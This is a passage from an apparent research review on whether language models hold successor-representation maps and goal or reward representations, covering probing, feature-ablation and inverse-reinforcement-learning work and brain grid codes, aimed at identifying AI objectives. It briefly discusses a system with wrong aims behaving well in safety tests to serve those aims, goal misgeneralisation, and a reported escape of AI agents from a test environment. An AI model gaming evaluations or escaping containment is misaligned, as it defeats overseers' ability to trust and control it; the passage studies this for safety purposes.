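*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024) is the most direct search for an SR in a model trained on ordinary text. Demircan and colleagues studied Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers. The model represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. Single entries are hard to interpret because the model can spread one concept over many entries and use one entry for several concepts.

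A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites such a list as a combination of features. Its training penalises both errors in reconstructing the original list and the total activity of the features. The second penalty makes it use few features for each list, and these are often easier to interpret than the original entries. An experimenter can set one feature to zero, convert the rest back into 8,192 numbers and let the model continue from there.

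### Learning from rewards in a prompt

In the first task, Llama played a text game with two choices per episode. The first choice, left or right, led to an apple or an orange and earned no points. The second choice then earned points. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes. It did much better than chance and often found the best pair of choices, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

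A temporal-difference error should respond to an increase in expected reward as well as to points earned. Suppose an agent has learned that the apple leads to 9 points but still values going left at 5. When it goes left and sees the apple, the error with γ = 0.99 is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 5 = 3.91, although the agent has earned nothing yet. Demircan and colleagues calculated these errors with a standard model-free learner fitted to Llama's choices, then looked for features that correlated with them. The best match was a feature in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. This feature also jumped when the experimenters changed the rewards or the routes in the middle of a game.

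Switching off this feature made Llama play significantly worse and made its choices less like the model-free learner's. The second effect did not appear when the researchers switched off the feature in the same block that was least related to the error. Forcing the original feature to a strongly negative number made later blocks represent values and errors less accurately. So the feature affects what the model does, and the changes in later blocks are roughly what one would expect from a corrupted learning signal.

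The second task used a five-by-five grid. Llama read the moves and rewards of a separate learning agent heading for a fixed goal, and had to predict the agent's next move. It predicted better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones. Switching off four features from the later half of the model, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agent's errors, made predictions clearly worse. Switching off four unrelated features had little effect.

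These results are good evidence of a learning signal but weak evidence about how the model divides a task into map and reward. Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's choices with those of the model-free learner, a version of it that counted only immediate points, and a rule that repeated earlier choices. They didn't fit a model-based planner or an SR agent, either of which might have made similar choices in such a small game.

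They also found features that tracked immediate rewards, which are the closest thing here to the reward list r. But the value of the second choice in the game is the number of points it earns, so rewards and values differ only at the first choice. A feature that tracks reward would therefore look much like one that tracks value.

### A map with no destination

Demircan and colleagues studied the SR itself in a third task, which had no rewards. They made a graph of 15 words in three communities of five. Each word had four neighbours, and two words in each community linked it to the other communities. Llama read 401 words from a random walk on this graph and had to predict the next word at each step. The best possible accuracy was 25%, because the walk chose among four neighbours at random. Llama reached this accuracy after about 100 steps.

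Predicting the next word in this task requires only T. The SR differs from T most clearly at the edges of a community. Suppose X and Y are the two linking words of one community, which are not neighbours, and Z is the word in another community that is next to X. The chance of a step from X is 0.25 to Z and 0 to Y. With γ = 0.9, however, the expected visits from X are 0.74 for Z and 0.85 for Y, because the walk tends to move around within a community before leaving it. A model with an SR should therefore place X closer to Y than to Z, while a model with only T should place it closer to Z.

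Llama's features matched the SR better than a learned transition matrix, with peak correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. The gap was wider for the learning signals, at 0.60 for the temporal-difference error used to learn an SR and 0.18 for a measure of how surprising each step was under the transition matrix. From about block 20, a linear probe could also identify which words link communities, information a model doesn't need to predict the next word. The SR was also the better match under a second method, which compares whole patterns of activity instead of single features.

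Switching off the feature in block 64 that best matched the temporal-difference error reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Random guessing among the 15 words would score 6.7%, so the model lost just under a third of its advantage over chance. Later features matched the SR less well, and the communities became less distinct in the next block. Demircan and colleagues describe control lesions for the two reward tasks but not for this one, so we can be less certain that the damage was specific.

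A model could also produce this result without predicting the future. A random walk on this graph looks the same forwards and backwards, so the words a walker will probably visit soon are also those it has probably visited lately. A feature that kept a fading record of recent words would therefore correlate with the SR, and language models need such records for many purposes. A one-way walk would distinguish the SR from a record of recent words because, as in the corridor, an SR gives no weight to places the agent can't return to.

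Even if the features are an SR, they represent only the predictive map, not a goal. The walk had no destination and no word was worth more than another, so there was no goal to vary and the experiment could not have revealed one. The reward tasks don't fill this gap, because each combination of task and block had its own autoencoder, and nothing in the results connects a reward feature in one task to a map feature in another.

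### Follow-up work on the learning signal

Nobody appears to have repeated the SR comparison in another language model. The nearest follow-up, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), studied values and errors in models from several families, mostly as they solved mathematics problems. It defined the value of a partly written solution as the chance that it would end in a correct answer. A probe that used fewer than 1% of the entries in a layer predicted this value about as well as one that used them all. A similarly small set of entries predicted how much each new paragraph raised or lowered that chance.

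In one Qwen model, setting the top 1% of these value entries to zero in layer 2 cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing random entries had little effect. Factual recall hardly changed, which suggests that the damage was not general. Zeroing the top 1% in layer 5 reduced mathematics accuracy to 1.2%, but Xu and colleagues tested factual recall only for layer 2. They also warn that the chosen entries may overlap with entries with unusually large activity, which could make removing them harmful for other reasons.

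This work supports the idea that language models represent progress towards success. It doesn't separate the goal from the predictive map, because the goal was always a correct answer and the probes measured value, which combines the two.

### Whether simpler statistics explain the map

A larger body of work examines how models come to represent a graph in their activity. It began when Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found that a model's representations of words rearrange to match a graph described only by a walk in the prompt. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk over it. With enough context, the two main components of the words' average activity formed a recognisable grid. The representations of neighbouring words moved closer together shortly before the model's predictions improved sharply, which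 Park and colleagues took as a sign that the model learns the structure before using it.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler account. An *induction circuit* copies earlier text using two mechanisms. One attaches information about the previous word to the current word, and the other looks up what followed the current word earlier in the text. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so copying the word that followed earlier gives a legal move.

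*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* tests this by removing attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The table shows approximate results for sets of 32 heads.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Picture of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| Heads that look up what came next | 0.40 | Preserved |
| Heads that copy the previous word | 0.30 | Disrupted |
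| Random other heads | 0.85 | – |

The second row is awkward for Park and colleagues, because the model kept its representation of the grid but still lost most of its accuracy. A calculation without any language model showed where that representation might come from. It assigned each word a random vector, then added the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round of this produced the grid.

The algebra of the SR explains why such a small operation is enough. Adding the average of the neighbours multiplies the original vectors by I + T, the first two terms of the series for M with γ set to 1. I + T has the same eigenvectors as M and also gives the most weight to the broadest patterns. A picture of the graph therefore isn't enough to tell whether a model has an SR or only mixes each word with the one before it, just as a grid-like code isn't enough to tell M from T.

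The objection applies less directly to the work of Demircan and colleagues. They recorded activity at the commas between words, where the previous token is the current word rather than its neighbour, and they compared the SR with T instead of relying on a picture. The simple account also doesn't explain everything Park and colleagues saw. The heads that copy the previous word are active from the start of a prompt, but the grid becomes visible only after many words.

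Copying also fails when the model must predict a pair of words it has never seen. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the walk was on a hidden four-by-four grid, and each location produced one of four words at random. After a long walk, the model gave higher scores to words from neighbouring locations than to words from elsewhere, even for transitions that had not occurred in the prompt. The model must have combined several observations to do this, but the result doesn't show that it predicted several steps ahead.

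### Maps that a model has but may not use

A planning agent also has to use its map to reach a goal. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found the same graph-like geometry in the open model families Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. They then gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked them to apply it to another word, which resembles finding a destination on a map. The models got about 40% right on a four-by-four grid, whereas some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. Since the models could follow the rule when given coordinates, Lepori and colleagues concluded that the maps the models had formed from the walk were largely "inert".

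In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) got models to use these maps more by putting solved examples before the problem. Each example had its own walk and a new assignment of words to locations, so the model couldn't copy the answer. Accuracy rose in all nine models tested. A probe recovered the map equally well with or without the examples, so the improvement did not come from a better map.

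The researchers then erased the part of the activity that held the map. This hurt predictions more than erasing a random part of the same size, and the difference grew when the prompt included solved examples. The map was also in a different place in prompts with examples, since a probe trained on them failed on prompts without examples, although both contained the same walk. Someone searching for a map or a goal therefore can't assume that a location found with one prompt will hold for another. Matsutani and colleagues add that better use of the map explains only part of the gain, because the model also learns shortcuts from the examples, such as ruling out unlikely words.

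### A destination that probes can read

The models in the work described so far had no destination to reach. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a goal to reach in a maze. At every step, the model received the whole maze as text, with letters marking its position and the goal, then wrote out some reasoning and chose a move. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

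The researchers recorded activity at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning began. They trained a probe to predict, from this activity and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or nothing. Applying the probe to every square produced a map of what the model represented. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It labelled the true goal square correctly 83 to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the maze, and the agent's square 72 to 100% of the time.

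But the probe also put those labels on many other squares nearby. If a probe marks nine squares as the goal and one is correct, it has found the goal but mislabeled eight squares. The square rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the true goal, even in the largest mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model holds a coarse map. The probe's training may have made the map look coarser, because they repeated the rare examples until goals were as common as the other kinds of square, which makes a probe label too many squares as goals.

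They also conclude that the map is non-linear, because a linear probe reached only 39% where a non-linear probe reached 76%. The comparison is unfair because the linear probe can only add a contribution from the activity to a contribution from the coordinates, and no such sum can label a square as the goal and the squares on both sides of it as open floor. A linear probe that predicted the goal's coordinates directly from the activity would be a better test.

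The decoded maps help explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. This suggests the model sometimes pursued its goal with a faulty map, though some moves would match a wrong map by chance. Checking the same moves against maps decoded from other mazes would show how many matches to expect by chance.

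### Before and after the reasoning

Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't guess later moves from its own earlier answers. They applied both kinds of probe before the model's reasoning and again just after it:

| What the probe had to recover | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
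| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% correct | Lower |
| Number of steps to the goal | Off by 3.2 on average | Off by 2.7 on average |

Reasoning seems to shift the model's internal activity from representing the layout of the maze towards representing the next move. Before reasoning, the activity contains more information about the surroundings and the later part of the route. A researcher who looked only at the moment of action would find a good signal for the next step and a poorer one for the destination.

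The evidence for a multi-step plan is weak. The probe's 7.3% accuracy on five moves is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but routes in a maze are not random sequences, and a probe could often predict several moves in a row from the rough positions of the agent and the goal. Larger probes did not do consistently better, which is some evidence that the probe was not solving the maze itself. Bush and colleagues controlled for this possibility more strongly by comparing their probes with probes on the raw board.

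These findings about the model's map, goal, plan and change of focus rest on probes alone. The researchers did try interventions, copying activity from one run into another for pairs of small mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the places where the probes had worked. Copying all layers at once did change it, but only at the text of the maze or just before the answer.

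That success is weak evidence about where the goal is. Replacing every layer's activity at the text of the maze is much like giving the model a different maze, and replacing it just before the answer can change the answer directly rather than the goal. The failures also don't show that the model doesn't use the information the probes decode, because the maze stays in the prompt and later layers can recover the original goal from it, much as the maze agent could still see the cheese.

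### A key with no door

One behavioural result bears on what the model treats as worth having. Arghal and colleagues added a key to some mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In mazes with a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it.

The second figure reflects a small effect. About 97% of all moves were optimal, so the key accounted for roughly 2% of moves, and some wrong moves would have gone towards it by accident. The key's influence was clearer when two routes were equally short and one contained a key. The model collected the key in 67% of those runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without the key (71% versus 76%).

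Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how keys work and stressed that the agent must collect one before opening a door. In SR terms, the model may attach a small reward weight to keys as well as a large one to the goal, or it might equally have a learned tendency to approach keys. The researchers did not probe for either, but this would be a good case for a search for reward weights because the key's usefulness can change while its position stays the same.

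### An experiment to join the two halves

Demircan and colleagues found a candidate map in a model that had no destination. Arghal and colleagues found a representation of the destination in a model, but did not compare that model's map with an SR. Their "cognitive map" records what is on each square now, whereas an SR records which squares the agent expects to visit. Testing the division that the theory predicts between map and destination would require looking for both in one model during one task.

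The prompt could begin with a walk through a new graph with some one-way links, so that future visits differ from past ones. Some words would come with coins and others with gems. A final sentence would give the values of coins and gems and the agent's location, and the model would have to choose its next move without writing anything first. Matsutani and colleagues' results suggest that solved examples from other graphs should help the model use the map. Training a single autoencoder on activity from the whole task would let researchers compare features of the map with features of the goal.

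If the model uses an SR with separate reward weights, changing the final sentence should change the goal features but not the map features, which represent expected visits. Copying the goal features from a run about gems into a run about coins should send the model towards gems from every starting word. Swapping the map features between starting words would test the map in the same way. Moving the coins without changing their worth would show whether the goal features are reward weights or a location marker. Using walks that favoured different routes would show whether the map still reflects the routes favoured earlier.

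The ban on written reasoning matters because writing gives the model a second place to keep its goal and plan. If the model writes that the exit is three squares to the right, it can reread that sentence before each move instead of holding the fact in its activations. An experimenter who overwrites the activations at one moment leaves the sentence in place, so the edit may fail even if it changed the right features. Text that lists the coming moves in order is also an explicit code for the future.

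Writing out its reasoning doesn't always help a model use its map. Lepori and colleagues removed the reasoning from two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and found that the larger one consistently did worse, while the smaller one sometimes did much better. So a researcher can't tell in advance how much of a plan is in the text. To find out, they could let the model write its reasoning, change the destination in the text, in the model's internal activity or in both, and see which change its next move follows. They would also need to change the destination in the original prompt, because the model can recover the old goal from there.

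## From finding a goal to knowing an objective

The edits described so far changed where agents went or how they got there. Saying what an agent is trying to achieve is a further step, because "goal" can mean at least four different things. Suppose an agent is in a corridor with a locked room at one end and the key at the other. The room contains food, and a green lamp always hangs above the food. During training, the agent earns a point each time it eats.

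The agent's *current target* is wherever it is heading now. An *instrumental subgoal* is a target the agent pursues only to reach another, as it pursues the key to reach the room. Its *lasting preference* is whatever makes it select some targets over others, in this corridor and elsewhere. The *training reward* is the point for eating, which the training program calculates and the agent may never represent. The preference need not match the reward, because the food and the green lamp were always together and training could have produced an agent that looks for food or one that looks for green lamps.

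Now an experimenter finds the agent's location marker and moves it to the middle of the corridor. The agent walks there from either end, so the edit has changed its target. But a food-seeking agent and a lamp-seeking agent would respond in the same way, because the edit replaces the chosen location without changing whatever chose it. Similarly, the edits to the maze agent's cheese marker redirected the agent without showing why it went for cheese.

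The experimenter would learn more by reading the marker than by moving it. With the food in one room and the lamp in another, the marker would show which the agent had selected. Selecting the lamp would be goal misgeneralisation. However, the test compares only two explanations, and an agent that marks the lamp might be looking for green objects, bright objects or anything that hangs from a ceiling.

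An experimenter can identify a subgoal by making it useless and checking whether the agent still pursues it. In Arghal and colleagues' mazes with a locked door, 98.6% of the language model's moves on the way to the key were optimal. Without the door, the model usually did not pick up the key, so the key was mostly a subgoal. An experimenter who read the model's target only while it was heading for the key might have mistaken the key for its final objective.

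The distinction matters more in safety tests. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong aims could still behave well in a test if that served those aims. Its current target, completing the test, would then be the same as that of a system with the right aims. A probe that found only this target would miss that completing the test was a subgoal for the system with the wrong aims.

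### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that a large set of rewards can make the same policy optimal. Their condition for a reward to fit contains the successor matrix. If M and T belong to the observed policy, a reward list r fits when

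(T − Tₐ)Mr ≥ 0

for every action a, where Tₐ holds the probabilities of each next state after that action. Since Mr is value, this means that no other action leads to a more valuable next state than the agent's own choice does.

In the corridor A→B→C→D, suppose the agent can step either way but always goes right, and its run ends at D. Let γ = 0.5, with a reward of 8 at D and a reward of b for each visit to B. At C, the agent can step to D, which is worth 8, or back to B, which is worth b + 2. It will keep going right as long as b is at most 6, so an observer can't tell whether the agent's reward at B is 0 or 5. Watching the same corridor for longer wouldn't help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited data.

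Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since rescaling every reward or adding a constant to all of them changes only their units and starting point, not the best policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an experimenter can remove much of the rest by changing the environment. In one of their examples, an agent always takes a shortest path to square x and might also value square y, which lies on some of those paths. A new maze puts x at least 11 steps away and y at most four. If the agent goes to y, the experimenter learns that it values y, and roughly how much compared with x.

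Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who could choose where every action leads could recover the reward of every state, apart from the scale's units and zero point. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If it is indifferent between staying in state B and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best state and a 40% chance of the worst, B is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single environment is much less informative. In simulated ten-by-ten mazes with rewards of up to 10, the best estimate from one maze had an error of more than 5.

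Cao, Cohen and Szpruch reached a similar conclusion for agents whose choices are partly random in a particular way. An observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching such an agent pursue the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

These methods all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) and its extension, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), study what happens when that assumption is wrong. Suppose an agent passes up a reward of 4 one step to its left for a reward three steps to its right. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 will conclude that the distant reward is at least 16. If the agent's discount factor is actually 0.9, the reward could be as low as 4.9. Human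 rewards are even harder to infer, because much behavioural research suggests that people don't discount by a constant factor.

Learning the reward and the decision rule together doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a learner that prefers simple explanations will always be left with some useless ones. For example, an agent that wants to reach D and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid D and always picks the option it ranks worst.

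Even an observer who knows the reward may be unable to predict the agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect a disease and blood pressure. Doctors deploy it on patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two causal models fit all the earlier data but favour different treatments for these patients, and the observer doesn't know which model the AI has learned. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's preference for the second treatment over the first could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

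The range widens if the AI has also learned its own idea of health. Suppose the AI's version agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure indicates health. The preference can then lie between −0.64 and 0.82. Bellot and colleagues proved that past behaviour can't rule out any action if the AI knows that something in the environment has changed but not how. So behaviour leaves both the agent's goal and its model of the world uncertain, and researchers who found one inside the agent would still need to find the other.

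### What access to the inside adds

The SR formula offers one way to get further, because it also works in reverse. If V = Mr, then

r = V − γTV.

An observer who can read the agent's values therefore needs only its policy, its discount factor and the layout to calculate the reward those values imply. If B has a reward of 5 in the corridor, the values of A, B, C and D are 3.5, 7, 4 and 8. Subtracting the discounted value of C from the value of B gives the reward at B, 7 − 0.5 × 4 = 5. The observer could not have learned this from the agent's movements alone.

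The calculation requires the correct γ. An observer who assumed γ = 0.9 would get 3.4 for B and −2.8 for A, and would wrongly conclude that the agent dislikes A. The values must also be accurate, be on a known scale, and be the ones the agent uses to choose. The last condition failed in Langosco and colleagues' coin game, where the value estimates and the actions reflected different preferences. Reading the reward weights directly would avoid the need for γ, but different combinations of map and weights can produce the same values.

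Even a perfect reading would show only that D is worth 8, not whether the agent values the food there or the lamp. To find out, the observer has to vary the food and the lamp separately, as in a behavioural experiment. But reading values lets the observer see small preferences that never change the agent's route. It also helps distinguish a weak preference from a lack of skill, since an agent may fail to reach something it values highly.

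### Aims that have no location

Navigation makes the problem look easier than it is because, in a maze, the goal is a place and the agent and the experimenter can use the same list of states. Aims such as "be honest" or "finish the project" have no location to mark, and there is no agreed list of states over which to compute M.

A researcher could try to define the states by hand. For a project, they might be "planned", "drafted", "submitted" and "approved", with a reward for reaching "approved". But an agent that aims for good work and an agent that aims only for approval could pass through the same four states with the same target. Adding an "approved but faulty" state would separate them only if the researcher thought of it and the agent made the same distinction. The researcher's choice of states therefore partly determines which objectives the search can find.

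Successor features suit honesty better than a goal state does, because honesty depends on what the agent does along the way, and successor features add that up. One feature could equal 1 whenever the agent asserts something it believes to be false, and a negative weight on that feature would make the agent avoid lying. But the feature depends on what the agent believes, so a researcher would have to read its beliefs reliably before looking for the weight. Finding that the agent predicts few lies would not show that it has this weight, because an agent that never expects to gain from lying would predict few lies too.

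Other aims depend on the past. A trip to the library helps keep a promise only if the agent has a book to return. An SR can handle this by treating each combination of place and open promises as a separate state, but ten possible promises would multiply the number of states by 1,024.

On one common definition, an agent considers its decision fair if it believes the result would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues proved that any behaviour is compatible with an agent believing its decisions are fair in this sense. An SR wouldn't reveal whether the agent believes this either, because it predicts what will follow from a state, not what would have happened to the same person under other circumstances.

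### The argument from shared geometry

Some researchers are more optimistic about the comparison with brains. In *Universality of geometric computation in brains, machines* (The Transmitter, 2026), Nina Miolane, who directs the Geometric Intelligence Lab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, responds to the escape of about 1,200 OpenAI agents from a test environment in July. She argues that containment isn't enough and that safety requires laws that predict what AI will do, much as engineers calculate in advance what load a bridge can bear. She thinks the brain suggests such laws exist.

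Webb and Miolane (2026) discuss the main evidence in *The Geometry of Consciousness*. Researchers recorded 150 neurons in a part of the mouse brain that keeps track of location. At any moment, the neurons' firing rates give a point in a 150-dimensional space, but the points lie on a torus, a two-dimensional surface shaped like a doughnut's. A code that repeats in two directions has this shape. If the code for left and right repeats every metre, walking a metre to the right takes the activity round a loop and back to where it started. The code for forwards and backwards adds a second loop, and the two loops together make the torus.

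Miolane says that networks trained to update their position from their own velocity also develop a torus, across different random initializations and architectures. Biologists have seen the torus in mice and rats, and to some extent in monkeys and humans. She attributes this to brains and networks both breaking space down into periodic waves, which resembles the eigenvector account of grid cells. The convergence may be less general than she suggests, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that grids depend heavily on the training target.

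Similar patterns can also come from different mechanisms. *Neural Correlates of Spatial Navigation in Primate Hippocampus*, a review, notes that grid-like firing is noisier and rarer in humans than in rodents, and may rely on self-motion differently in each. If similar patterns may reflect different mechanisms even in two mammals, they can't establish that a mammal and a network use the same algorithm.

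Even if the torus were universal, a law about it would predict only how an agent keeps track of its position, not where it goes next. An agent that seeks the food in a room and one that avoids it could have identical tori.

To support a claim about objectives, researchers would need to find a geometry for choosing targets that different networks share. They could align the maps of two networks using runs in which neither had a goal, then copy a target from one network into the other. If the second network went to the corresponding place from any starting point, the two would share a code for targets. To show that networks also share a code for preferences, researchers would have to learn from one network how a preference for food differs from a preference for lamps, then use that difference to predict which of the two another network would choose in an unfamiliar room.

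### Maps of emotions and values

If the brain maps ideas as well as rooms, abstract goals might have locations on that map. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, looked for such a map in 18 people. The participants watched one facial expression change into another, or read two phrases in turn, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Each change corresponded to a movement on a plane with pleasantness and arousal as its axes.

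A scanner can't pick out single grid cells, but it can measure their combined signal. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* explains that this signal should rise and fall six times as the direction of movement goes through a full circle, because a triangular lattice looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees. Ma and Kragel found this pattern in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Responses to pairs of movements along the supposed grid axes had an average correlation of 0.080, compared with 0.073 when one of the movements was off the axes. The difference is small, but they found no such effect for patterns that repeated three, four, five, seven or eight times.

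The grid's orientation in the phrase task also predicted responses to faces, and vice versa. One of these predictions no longer held when the researchers defined the plane differently. They found no grid-like signal in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are best known, though the scanner's signal was weaker there.

This is evidence that people have a map of emotions, but not evidence of what they want. One axis of the map is pleasantness, which is close to value, but a person's position on the map reflects the emotion they are considering, not one they are trying to reach. The participants only had to judge whether pleasantness or arousal had changed. The grid-like signal was not significantly stronger when their judgments agreed with later ratings, but a separate signal for the distance between the two emotions did predict agreement.

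*Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* (Nitsch, Garvert and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing the split between map and value. Its 46 participants watched the values of two options change and then chose the one that would be worth more at the next step. Each pair of values was a point on a plane. The entorhinal cortex showed a grid-like signal for movement across this plane, while the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and other regions tracked the difference between the two values. The choice depends only on this difference, so the points (30, 50) and (60, 80) lead to the same choice even though they are far apart on the map, because both favour the second option by 20.

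This division resembles the one in SR theory, but the map was not independent of the task, because the grid lined up with the axis most useful for choosing. The experimenters also set the preference by paying participants a bonus for choosing the more valuable option. The study therefore shows how a brain might use a map to serve a known objective, which is a different problem from discovering an unknown one.

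It is also unclear how much these maps guide behaviour. Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, had people learn several target locations, then rotated all the targets at once without warning. People adjusted quickly, but the grid-like signal rotated only later, so it can't explain the fastest part of the adjustment. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space*, a study of how people map their impressions of others, describes its evidence for a grid as incomplete.

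Researchers could learn about objectives from an abstract map only if they found the point on it that a person wants to reach. Two people might share a map of emotions while one wants calm and the other excitement. A signal that marked calm for the first and excitement for the second, whatever they were feeling at the time, would represent a target on a map of something other than physical places. The signal would be evidence of a lasting preference only if it also predicted what each person chose in new situations, such as how to spend a free evening. Honesty would be a harder case, because researchers would first need a map that separates a sincere answer from a lie in the same words.
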